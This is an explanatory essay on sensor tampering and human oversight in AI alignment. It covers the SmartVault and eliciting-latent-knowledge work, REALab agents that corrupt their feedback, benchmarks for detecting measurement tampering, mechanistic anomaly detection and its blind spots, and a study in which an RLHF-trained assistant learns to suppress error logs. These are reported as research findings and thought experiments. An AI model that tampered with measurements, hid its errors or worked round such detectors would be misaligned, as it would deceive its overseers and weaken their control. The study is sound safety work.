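# Why human overseers lack the untampered ground truth that physical sensors have

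## What is sensor tampering, and why is it a matter of fact?

Developers usually train an AI system by scoring the outcomes of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The people whose judgments train the system, or who select and approve what it does, are its overseers. In most real tasks, the score is based on a measurement of the outcome rather than the outcome itself. For example, a model that writes code is scored on whether its program passes a set of tests, though the developers want a program that works on every input. This arrangement can go wrong through sensor tampering, in which the AI interferes with the measuring device, or with the path the data take from it, so that the score is high whether or not the result is good. Sensor tampering is a long-standing concern in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

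A doctored camera image is false because it misrepresents a physical fact, such as whether a diamond is in a vault. Manipulating a person's judgment seems like a similar problem, but once an AI has changed someone's mind, it is often unclear what that person would have judged otherwise. The camera case is simpler, and most of the vocabulary for both comes from it.

### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building with sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI operates them.

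This AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, and the developers train a model to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted video the model rates highest. Most of the interesting sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

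The design is flawed because it rates only the video, so two sequences of actions that produce the same video get the same score. In one, the doors might lock in time and keep the diamond on its pedestal, while in the other the robber walks out with it and the camera transmits a picture of a diamond. This can happen without any ill will from the AI. A search that is good enough at finding videos that rate highly will also find fake ones, and it will choose them wherever faking the video is easier than guarding the diamond.

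Here, the state is how the world is, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The reading is what a sensor or a person reports about the state. The ground truth is a fact that holds regardless of the reading and determines whether the reading is right or wrong. In the SmartVault, the ground truth comes from the state, and the search optimises the reading.

The AI's internal computation is a second source of information about the state. Suppose a robber is about to doctor the camera so that it shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image. Its computation must somehow reflect the doctoring, or the forecast would have been different. Christiano and colleagues say that the model "knows" about the tampering, which here need only mean that the computation contains information that does not appear in the video. Getting an AI to report such information is the problem of eliciting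 latent knowledge, or ELK. They propose attaching a second output to the predictor, a reporter, which shares its internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the actuators, any tampering is so clumsy that people spot it, and people supply the right answers. One then hopes that the reporter goes on answering correctly when the actions become too complicated to check. To see how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic dependencies. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, giving what is at that point. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's whereabouts, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in the robber's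 pack" and "out of the country". (They do not claim that real neural networks work this way. The assumption gives them a possible case, and a training method that fails in a possible case is not the worst-case guarantee they are after.)

Two different reporters now fit the training data. A direct translator goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the one with the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video from the predictor's network, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the reporter was supposed to help. Mistakes in the training labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the labels better than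 the translator does. If training produces a simulator, the search again does best by choosing actions that fool the viewer.

The diamond's location is still a matter of fact. Christiano and colleagues write that the facts in question are "not philosophically fraught", and people understand what it means for a camera not to show what is happening in front of it.

### What counts as tampering

Write $S$ for the state, $R$ for the reading and $a$ for what the AI does. Normally the AI affects the reading only by way of the state: it locks the door, the diamond stays, and the camera shows a diamond. Tampering is an action that changes $R$ other than through $S$. To test for it, hold the state fixed and vary the action. If $a_0$ is the action of leaving the sensor alone, then $a$ reaches the reading by a side route when

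$$R(a, s) \neq R(a_0, s) \quad \text{for some state } s.$$

A looped recording meets the condition. With the vault empty, an untouched camera shows a bare pedestal and the looped one shows a diamond.

Under this definition, tampering requires neither intent nor a false picture. Suppose the AI loops the footage while the diamond is still in its place. The picture is correct, but only by luck, since it would have looked the same with the diamond gone. Where the diamond is and whether the picture would have changed if the diamond had been elsewhere are separate facts. Both are physical facts about the diamond, the camera and its wiring, and neither depends on anyone's opinion.

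Taken literally, though, the condition counts too many things as tampering. Wiping dust off the lens or turning on the light changes the reading without moving the diamond. To exclude these cases, we have to add that tampering stops the reading from depending on the state in the normal way, and then say what the normal way is. This is easy for a camera, because the picture should change when the room does, and a clean lens helps. It is much harder for a human judgment, which is also a kind of reading.

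Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, built both a mathematical model and a simulator around the same idea. Their field is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. The textbook model there, the Markov decision process, has the reward arriving intact by assumption, so that tampering cannot even be stated. Kumar and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, drop that assumption. In their corrupt-feedback version the agent sends a query $K_t$, and a feedback provider computes the true feedback $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. What the agent receives is

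$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),$$

where $c$ is a corruption function. Since $c$ depends on the state of the world, and the agent's actions change the state of the world, the agent can change the feedback it gets. A separate true reward function $r$ defines the task. The agent never observes it, and the experimenters use it only to evaluate how well the agent did.

The simulator stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push around like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the reading temporarily, while moving the other falsifies it permanently. The agent's task is to gather apples. One agent, which learned from moment-to-moment reward, ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks and carried them off, because moving them raised the observed reward far more than any apple could. Another, which learned from advice about the value of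 each next action, gathered apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block instead. A third, which learned by imitating demonstrations, left the blocks alone.

The experimenters knew that two of the agents had tampered because the simulator let them compare the value written to the blocks with the value later read off them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback mechanism working, but they can measure the amount of corruption. That is enough for ground truth, since the reading is wrong by the same amount in either case.

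The true reward is harder to define when the feedback comes from a person. In one of the paper's running examples, an automated assistant could steer its user towards addictive games, because a user with that habit is easier to please. Kumar and colleagues first say that the assistant should conform to the user's current preferences, which treats those preferences as the true ones. Their formal version instead defines the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". The two could easily differ, since a person's current preferences may be ill-informed or already shaped by an earlier manipulator. They don't argue for either definition, but stipulate that a true reward exists and that the feedback is accurate before anything corrupts it, so that they can study tampering on its own. That is harmless for the blocks, where the true value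 is whatever number the provider wrote, but for the user it assumes what is in dispute.

### A fact that overseers may not be able to reach

The diamond can have a definite location even if an overseer has no way to find out what it is. ARC's argument about the two reporters already suggested this informally, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns it into theorems.

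The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects and nodes for the agent's decision and the utility that training rewards. A variable is latent for someone who does not observe it directly. Developers cannot base a reward directly on a variable that is latent for them, so their feedback on questions about it is at best an informed guess. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. In suitable environments, truthful and honest answers are the same for a capable enough agent with enough information, so rewarding true answers can seem like a way to get honest ones.

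Their example of how this goes wrong is about code. An agent learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether snippets of code are correct. Suppose every label is right. Later the agent is given snippets with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. It may have learned to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and the training data are consistent with both. Whether the code meets its specification is a matter of fact, but nothing in the training forces the agent to report it.

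In the theorems, an evaluator $E$, which may be a person or a mechanism, gives a best guess at the answer. The agent scores 1 if it matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's answer is an evaluation simulator, the general form of ARC's human simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every shift in the distribution of situations it faces.

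In Theorem 5.1 Friedl and colleagues consider an evaluator who gets some training questions wrong in a way that the agent can learn to predict. They show that no robustly capable agent is then honest, and that all such agents simulate the evaluator. A mistake is learnable when, for some question in some training situation,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o),$$

where $Y$ is the variable in question and $o$ is what the agent observes. In words, the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. Random slips do not qualify, because nobody can predict them. The proof is short. Reward goes to agreement with the evaluator, so on such a question the optimal answer is the evaluator's likely verdict, and a capable agent gives it while its own model of the world favours another answer.

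Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is never wrong on the training distributions but is wrong on at least one distribution outside them. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a utility function that rewards the true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both make the same policies optimal throughout training, so an agent that pursues agreement everywhere is optimal in training but gives wrong answers where the evaluator is wrong.

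Theorem 5.1 relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt about what capable agents must have learned, so it covers almost all environments of a particular kind. In these environments there is a single decision and a single utility, the best policy depends on the state of the world, and the agent's answer affects nothing else that its reward depends on. In particular, the agent cannot influence the evaluator, so the dishonesty in the theorem arises without any tampering. The framework also assumes that developers and agent describe the world with the same variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it is useful here because the ground truth then exists by assumption, and honest reporting still cannot be guaranteed.

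Theorem 5.2 is not very surprising once one accepts its assumption that training may return any agent with a perfect training record. Such a procedure may return a bad agent, though the theorem doesn't say how probable that is. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, and if developers had good reason to think that theirs favours the direct translator, the theorem would not apply to them. ARC itself has suggested that in very simple toy worlds there is little reason to expect the simulator to be easier to learn. So "impossibility" in the title means that developers cannot be certain of getting a good agent if their feedback depends only on what the agent does. Evidence from inside the model remains a possible solution, and Friedl and colleagues recommend work on it but do not offer a method.

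Theorem 5.1 is probably the more troubling of the two in practice. Large collections of human labels are likely to contain some systematic error, and when they do, the reward gives the agent an incentive to simulate the evaluator. However, robust capability is an idealisation, and an agent that falls short of optimal may never learn the rarer patterns in its evaluators' mistakes.

### What one can do with a fact

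The most direct way to check a fact is to measure it with another instrument. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle saw the planet through a Fraunhofer telescope and corrected its calculated position by a degree. The planet's position did not depend on anyone observing it, so a better sensor could check the inference. An owner who distrusts the SmartVault's camera can similarly add a second camera, a scale under the pedestal, or cameras that watch the other cameras. Because all these devices provide information about the same physical state, agreement among them is some evidence that their readings are correct.

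Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. ARC is looking for methods that hold in the worst case, and a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors, which one would learn only by experience. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that the owner keeps buying equipment to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it.

Because tampering is a matter of fact, researchers can also build tests with known answers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four such tests for language models. In the one closest to the SmartVault, each item is a short Python program. It creates a vault (in effect a list) containing a diamond object, and a protector and a robber then take turns running code on it. Three measurements follow: how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how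 hard the hardest is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The ground truth is whether a diamond object is still in the list at the end, which anyone can check by running the program.

Some programs make all three measurements positive for the wrong reason. In one of them, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault and rewrites two of the vault's functions so that the vault always reports the right shine and prints the right description. The robber then takes the diamond, but every measurement is still positive. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive, unlike a real positive, where the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

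The training data include a trusted set of 5,000 programs that use only simple actions, and in these the measurements always match the truth. An untrusted set of 20,000 programs also includes complicated actions. In the untrusted set, 40% of the programs are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% are plain negatives, and the remaining 15% have measurements that disagree. Like an overseer, the detector has the measurements for both sets but not the true labels of the untrusted one, which the experimenters withhold for scoring. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores one half. To get an upper bound, the experimenters train another detector on the withheld labels.

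The other three tests use different material. One uses stories about an AI with a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews the transactions, and the AI sometimes plans to forge all of this evidence. Another uses convoluted instructions for rewriting a text. The last is about whether a Python function that passes its tests is correct. In one example, a function is meant to add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes when the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

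The ground truth for the diamond programs is as reliable as the Python interpreter. For the functions, it depends on reference solutions, and Roger and colleagues put the error rate below 5% where GPT-4 wrote them. For the stories and the rewritten texts, they used GPT-4's answer to a direct question, such as whether the company's account really holds the money. They did this to limit costs, and the answers are usable as labels, but only the diamond and function sets have a ground truth that does not depend on a model's opinion of a text.

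The results were mixed. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple comparison methods. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. They fell well short of it according to the results section, but nearly matched it according to the summary and discussion. On the stories and the rewritten texts, the best technique clearly improved on the simple methods, but on the functions no technique did. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, so the scores are now dated. One limitation would also apply to larger models. The experimenters wrote the tampering into the data themselves, and no AI was under pressure to get past the detectors. Tampering by an AI that trains against a detector is harder to catch than tampering in a fixed list of programs.

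### Tampering that stops halfway

On the stories and the rewritten texts, the best-performing technique was what Roger and colleagues call probing for evidence of tamper. They train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another, then apply it to cases where all of them are positive. For example, two cameras might watch a diamond on a pedestal. If an AI tries to hack both cameras but succeeds with only one, one picture shows a diamond and the other doesn't. If an AI honestly tries to guard the diamond and fails, both pictures show an empty pedestal. A plan that would have produced contradictory measurements had it gone slightly wrong is therefore suspect even when it succeeds. Roger and colleagues consider this approach promising but speculative, and are unsure whether the idea is fully coherent.

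Disagreement between two cameras is evidence of tampering only because both show the same pedestal. The diamond either is or is not on it, so the pictures should agree.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, 2022) set out a more ambitious plan along similar lines. The plan is to collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault, then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's own workings, of why it predicts that steady image. Roughly, the explanation might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the cameras pick up light reflecting off it. When the diamond appears on camera in a new case, one checks whether it appears for the same reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a familiar result came about for an unfamiliar reason. If the footage is looped, the cameras no longer record light from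 the atoms, so the explanation fails. It also fails if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, because the image then stays the same due to the robber's skill rather than the stability of the atoms.

ARC considers the extreme case of a replica diamond that is correct down to the position of each atom. It argues that the normal explanation for why the diamond still appears on camera does not apply even then, because ordinary stability is stability under small disturbances, and the swap is an enormous disturbance that someone engineered to leave no trace. If a robber did something after which the diamond kept appearing for the normal reason, one could plausibly define that as not stealing it. This is the only case in the SmartVault literature where the fact of tampering depends partly on a definition, and it is so remote from any real burglary that it hardly weakens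 the claim that tampering is a matter of fact.

The more serious problem is telling unusual events from bad ones. After leaving ARC, where he had worked on the programme, David Matolcsi set out his doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the reference cases. The SmartVault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots the attackers down, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. The question is whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would put this case on the safe side and sensor tampering on the other. His former colleagues accept that something as exotic as nanobots would set off false alarms. He suspects that a robber with a slightly different make of drill might too, though he concedes that the two sides have little to disagree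 about without a working algorithm.

ARC proposed using the fragility of tampering to detect it. The method deletes some of the actions that the AI proposes and uses the predictor to estimate what the cameras would then show. If some subset of the actions would produce inconsistent camera footage, the plan contains tampering. The nanobot defence would pass, because deleting part of it would let the diamond be stolen, and both cameras would show that it was gone.

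Matolcsi calls this clever and possibly useful, but lists several problems. Nobody knows how to do the deletions in a principled way, and he sees no clear link between them and ARC's work on explanations. The number of subsets also doubles with every action, although he expects that some efficient search could solve this. A harder case is an AI that hires people to doctor the cameras, or builds a second AI to do it. If half of the hiring is deleted, the tampering either still happens or it doesn't, and the cameras agree in both cases. One could instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with one camera". But the explanation of an honest defence also contains parts like "gravity is constant", and he doesn't know what pictures would be predicted without that.

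Matolcsi's last objection is that the test can flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras, and the AI protects them all. If half of the AI's actions are deleted, the robber can tamper with one camera but not the other. The cameras then show conflicting pictures, and the method flags the AI even though it tampered with nothing. Roger and colleagues had already noticed the same problem with tampering by outsiders. Matolcsi says ARC accepts this as a weakness and has no fix.

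In each of these cases, we can tell whether a detector's error is a false alarm or a miss. An alarm about the nanobots would be false because they never got the diamond out. If the detector raised no alarm about the hired people, it would miss real tampering, since they did doctor the cameras. Matolcsi and ARC agree on what the right answer is, so they can argue productively about whether a method can find it.

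The method has not advanced much since. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post on ARC's site, a researcher there, speaking for himself, writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models perform well.

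## Why can a human overseer not be treated as one more camera?

A person who watches a video and approves or rejects what an AI did is also a measuring device, since they observe an event and produce a verdict. Developers protect cameras by checking one against another and looking for signs of interference. Whether they can protect overseers the same way depends on what the verdict measures.

An overseer watching a simulated robot hand reach for a ball may have to judge whether the hand grasped the ball, which is a factual question, or whether the outcome was good, which is an evaluative one. On the factual question she is a kind of camera and can be plainly wrong, because the hand is either holding the ball or not. It is much less clear what would make her answer to the evaluative question wrong. Most real ratings mix the two. For example, a thumbs-up for a programming assistant reflects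 both what the user thinks the assistant did and how much the user cares about it.

### When the overseer gets the facts wrong

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, so the AI got positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. A camera at another angle would have exposed the mistake.

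Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how such mistakes affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fine-tuning language models. People compare pairs of runs by an AI, developers fit a numerical score to their choices, and training pushes the AI towards high scores. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluator sees everything. If she does, enough comparisons reveal how much she values each run, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

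Lang and colleagues drop this assumption. Let $s$ be everything that happened in a run, $O(s)$ the part that the evaluator sees, and $G(s)$ how good the run is by her own values. From what she sees she forms a belief, which gives each possible run $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$. Her feedback then reflects the value she expects the run to have,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s'),$$

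and standard RLHF trains the AI to maximise this instead of $G$.

In their main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver, then tries and fails to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. If the error appears there, she counts +1 for the driver and −5 for the error, for a total of −4. But the assistant can add a few characters to its command to discard error messages. The log then mentions only the driver, and an evaluator who assumes that the assistant never tried to install CUDA scores the run at +1. Unless she is suspicious enough of logs that don't mention CUDA, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

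Lang and colleagues define two failures of this sort by comparing the AI that RLHF produces with one that is truly best by the evaluator's values. A run's overestimation error is $\max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s))$, and its underestimation error is $\max(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$. The trained AI shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher than the best AI's and it also looks better to the evaluator on average. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower but it does worse by the evaluator's values. An overjustifying AI corrects an unduly low opinion of its work but loses more than the correction is worth, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

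Assuming that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator, they prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the trained AI is not truly the best and the truly best AI is not the one that looks best. How good an AI looks on average equals how good it is, plus its average overestimation error, minus its average underestimation error. The trained AI looks better than the best AI but is worse, so it must have a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error than the best AI.

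An evaluator cannot solve this problem by being more or less trusting in general. In another example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on verbose logging, which produces output the evaluator would rather not read. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, trusting silent logs led to an assistant that skipped the installation, while distrusting them led to one that produced needlessly long logs. An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaves could give correct feedback without observing anything, but no real evaluator can do this.

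In all these examples, the evaluator is just a poor camera. Both errors compare how a run looks with $G(s)$, the value of what really happened, and $G$ is fixed. The model has a single evaluator with fixed values and no inner state that could change over time, so an AI can mislead her about the log but can't change what she wants.

One remedy is to find out what the evaluator believed, since the mistake lies in her beliefs. If we know she thought the robot hand was holding the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping, and training can then reward grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this on toy versions of the installation tasks by telling the learner how the evaluator forms her beliefs. The standard method failed in all four cases. The informed learner found the best behaviour in three, though the paper attributes one of these to luck. More feedback would not remove the remaining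 uncertainty, because a successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The learner can infer from her feedback only the average value she puts on the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. It could therefore conclude that she especially values successful installations with suppressed errors.

Lang and Forré make the approach more realistic, because nobody forms probabilities over complete histories of what a machine did. They suppose that the evaluator thinks in features, such as "the ball is grasped". A list $\lambda(\xi)$ gives the true strength of each feature in a run $\xi$, and another list $\epsilon(o)$ gives the strengths she believes in after seeing an observation $o$. If she puts the value $R(\omega)$ on feature $\omega$, then the true value of the run and the value she reports are

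$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)(\omega)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)(\omega)\, R(\omega).$$

The same $R$ appears in both sums, so feedback about what she believed can reveal the value of what happened. Their Theorem 2.11 shows that it reveals the value of every run if each run's true feature list is a weighted sum of feature lists that she believes on some occasion. Suppose evaluators believe that the ball is grasped only when they also believe that it is lifted. Their feedback then gives the combined value of grasping and lifting, so nobody can tell from it how they would value a hand that grasps the ball and leaves it on the table.

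Knowing something about the evaluator's values can close such gaps. In one example, a hand moves on a two-by-two grid and can press a button, but the evaluator sees the grid only from below and can't always tell whether the hand is over the button. If we assume that only pressing the button can matter to her, and that she doesn't care how the scene is rotated or reflected, the learner can work out from her feedback how she values every run. The feedback isn't enough without the assumption about rotation and reflection.

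This is all theory, and Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a list of the features that real evaluators use. They suggest building a substitute from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave the experiments to others. They also mention a trivial case, which marks the limit of the camera comparison. Suppose the evaluator uses a single feature, "goodness". Measuring how strongly each run has this feature requires already knowing how good the run is, which the feedback was supposed to reveal. For grasping, the experimenters can look up the answer in the simulator, but it has no variable for goodness.

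### What a judgment of value could be wrong about

Suppose an AI proposes to close a town's small hospital and send its patients to a larger one further away. The overseer rejects the plan because the residents would lose something they care about. After a long conversation with the AI, she approves it. The AI did not lie to her, and she knew the relevant facts from the start. Whether the AI tampered with her depends on what her approval is supposed to track, and philosophers disagree about that.

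According to moral realism, some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. An overseer's judgment is then evidence about a moral fact, and it can mislead like any other evidence. The best argument for realism is that it makes sense of moral error. Whole societies approved of slavery, and it seems wrong to say only that their preferences differed from ours, or that slavery became bad when opinion turned against it. People also argue about morality as if there were something to get right. For a realist, tampering with an overseer is much like tampering with a camera, because it makes her judgment depend less on the moral facts. If the AI helped her see a consideration she had overlooked, it made her judgment depend more on those facts, much as cleaning a lens improves a camera's picture. If it merely flattered her, it tampered with her even if closing the hospital is right, just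 as looping the footage is tampering even while the diamond is in the vault.

So a realist can hold that evaluative judgments have a ground truth, but it is hard to check. Astronomers could look for Neptune with a telescope, whereas nobody has an instrument for detecting moral facts. One can ask other people, but they judge in similar ways, so an AI that can persuade one of them can probably persuade the rest. Realists may reply that mathematicians also do without instruments. That is a fair reply, and it gives some reason to think that careful people can catch a bad moral argument. But a mathematician can break a proof into steps that a computer verifies, and nobody knows how to do that for a moral argument such as the case against a hospital.

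On ideal-response views, an outcome is good if a suitably idealized person would judge it good. An overseer can therefore be wrong even if there are no moral facts independent of anyone's concerns. If she approves the closure because she misread the ambulance times, she is wrong by her own standards, since she would withdraw her approval if she knew the real times. On this view, she should care about the right answer because it is what a better-placed version of herself would tell her. Tampering is then influence that moves her actual judgment away from the ideal one.

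To apply this, someone has to choose a baseline, which is the idealized version of the human whose judgment counts as untampered. The main candidates are the informed human, who knows all the relevant facts; the reflective human, who has deliberated long and carefully; and the uninfluenced human, whose brain the AI never affected. They can easily disagree about the hospital. The reflective human might come across the AI's arguments and accept them, while the uninfluenced human, who never heard them from the AI, might still object. Also, if we idealize the overseer starting from how she is now, the conversation may already have changed the ideal judge too, a problem that doesn't arise with the diamond.

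On a plain preference view, a good outcome, for the purposes of oversight, is one that the overseer in fact prefers. The view is appealing because it takes people at their word and lets no expert or AI overrule them based on what they would want if they were wiser. It is also close to what developers do when they train on ratings. But it means that changing the overseer's preference changes which outcome counts as good. Once she prefers to close a hospital, closing it is the good outcome, and her approval is accurate. Likewise, an owner whom the AI has persuaded to want an empty vault isn't wrong about anything, unlike a camera that shows a diamond in the empty vault.

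Defenders can fix a date and score the AI by what she wanted before the conversation. That gives a baseline her later judgment can depart from, so tampering is possible again. But every later change of mind then counts as a departure, even one she had good reason to make. Defenders can instead appeal to her preferences about how her mind changes, since she may want to be open to evidence but not to flattery. This is probably the best version of the view, but it requires those preferences to be clear and stable, and an AI that can change what she wants for the town can perhaps change those preferences too.

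### Why her behaviour doesn't reveal what she really values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an overseer's conduct alone cannot show what she really values. We therefore cannot avoid the philosophy by inferring her values from her conduct and comparing them with the approval that the AI obtained.

Suppose a person is described by a reward function $R$, which states her values numerically, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and includes her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$, and any pair $(p, R)$ that yields $\pi$ fits the evidence. Suppose also that the AI knows $\pi$ perfectly, so it knows what she would do in every possible situation, including those in which the AI never spoke to her. Any reward function is still compatible with any behaviour, because it can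 be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the values.

In the hospital example, the overseer votes to keep the hospital open if she hasn't had the conversation, and votes to close it if she has. Two accounts that attribute opposite values to her both fit these votes.

| Account | What she values | How she reasons | Vote without the conversation | Vote after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
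| Overridden | Keep = 1, close = 0 | Soundly at first; after the conversation she votes to close whatever she values | Keep | Close |
| Corrected | Keep = 0, close = 1 | Badly at first, out of habit; soundly after the conversation | Keep | Close |

Armstrong and Mindermann define an AI as overriding a person's values when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. Regret is the best value the AI could have brought about minus the value it did bring about. If she was overridden, talking to her has a regret of $1 - 0 = 1$ and leaving her alone has a regret of 0. If she was corrected, the regrets are reversed. So the same votes show either that the AI overrode her by speaking or that it would have overridden her by keeping quiet. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their definition has no neutral default, and failing to help someone out of her mistakes also counts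 as overriding her.

Their own model of overriding includes another rival account, in which the person reasons perfectly throughout but has different values in the situations where the AI has intervened. On that account, too, she gets what she wants. We can say that the AI overrode her earlier preference only if we have already chosen between these accounts, and her behaviour isn't enough to determine which one is right.

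Footage of a diamond fits both a full vault with a working camera and an empty vault with a hacked one, but the owner can open the vault to find out which it is. Watching a human overseer in one more situation provides no such check, because in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup the AI already has all of her behaviour.

Choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as Occam's razor advises, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and values by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If we reverse the values in any pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever values it receives, the new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who competently pursues her aims from one who reliably defeats her own. Some absurd accounts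 are close to the simplest of all, such as one in which a person values nothing and acts out a fixed script.

They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than these absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

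None of this makes people's values unknowable, since people attribute values and mistakes to one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would settle the rest. Hardly anyone thinks that a social security number is a reason to pay more for wine, so we attribute its effect to the planner rather than to the person's values. Similarly, most people would say that the AI overrode the overseer if it had kept her awake for two nights before she changed her vote, but that it corrected her if it had shown her that she misread the ambulance times.

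This is a good reply, and the theorem is best understood as showing how much we need such assumptions. They help least where the AI offered a new argument about what a town owes its residents. Whether her reasoning got better or worse then depends on whether the argument is good, and people who disagree about the argument will disagree about her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case from Slovic and Tversky's 1974 research on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of them. Their answers before and after do not show whether they had corrected a mistake or merely given in.

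### But isn't a brain a physical object?

The overseer's brain is a source of evidence, in addition to their behaviour. If the AI interfered with the brain, that is a physical fact about the brain, just as a looped recording is a physical fact about the camera.

For some kinds of interference, a human overseer can be treated as one more camera. Christiano and colleagues imagine footage of people who look safe and happy, and list what might be wrong. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera's photodetectors may have failed. The camera may work but point at a moving picture, at automata built to look like people, or at actors trained to seem happy. The original people may still be there, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each possibility breaks the usual causal route from happy people to footage of them, and the footage looks normal only because someone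 worked to make it so. All of these possibilities concern physical facts, and an AI could put the same tiny computers into the person watching the footage.

Their example of a man called Bob shows why such cases are clear. Alice asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". She assumes he learned this at some point and is now recalling it. But suppose a tiny machine has replaced the part of his brain that does the recalling, and it computes the answer and makes his neurons produce it. Alice's explanation is then false, even though Bob's answer is true. She doesn't need to know how memory works to see this, because the machine has replaced the normal process of recall.

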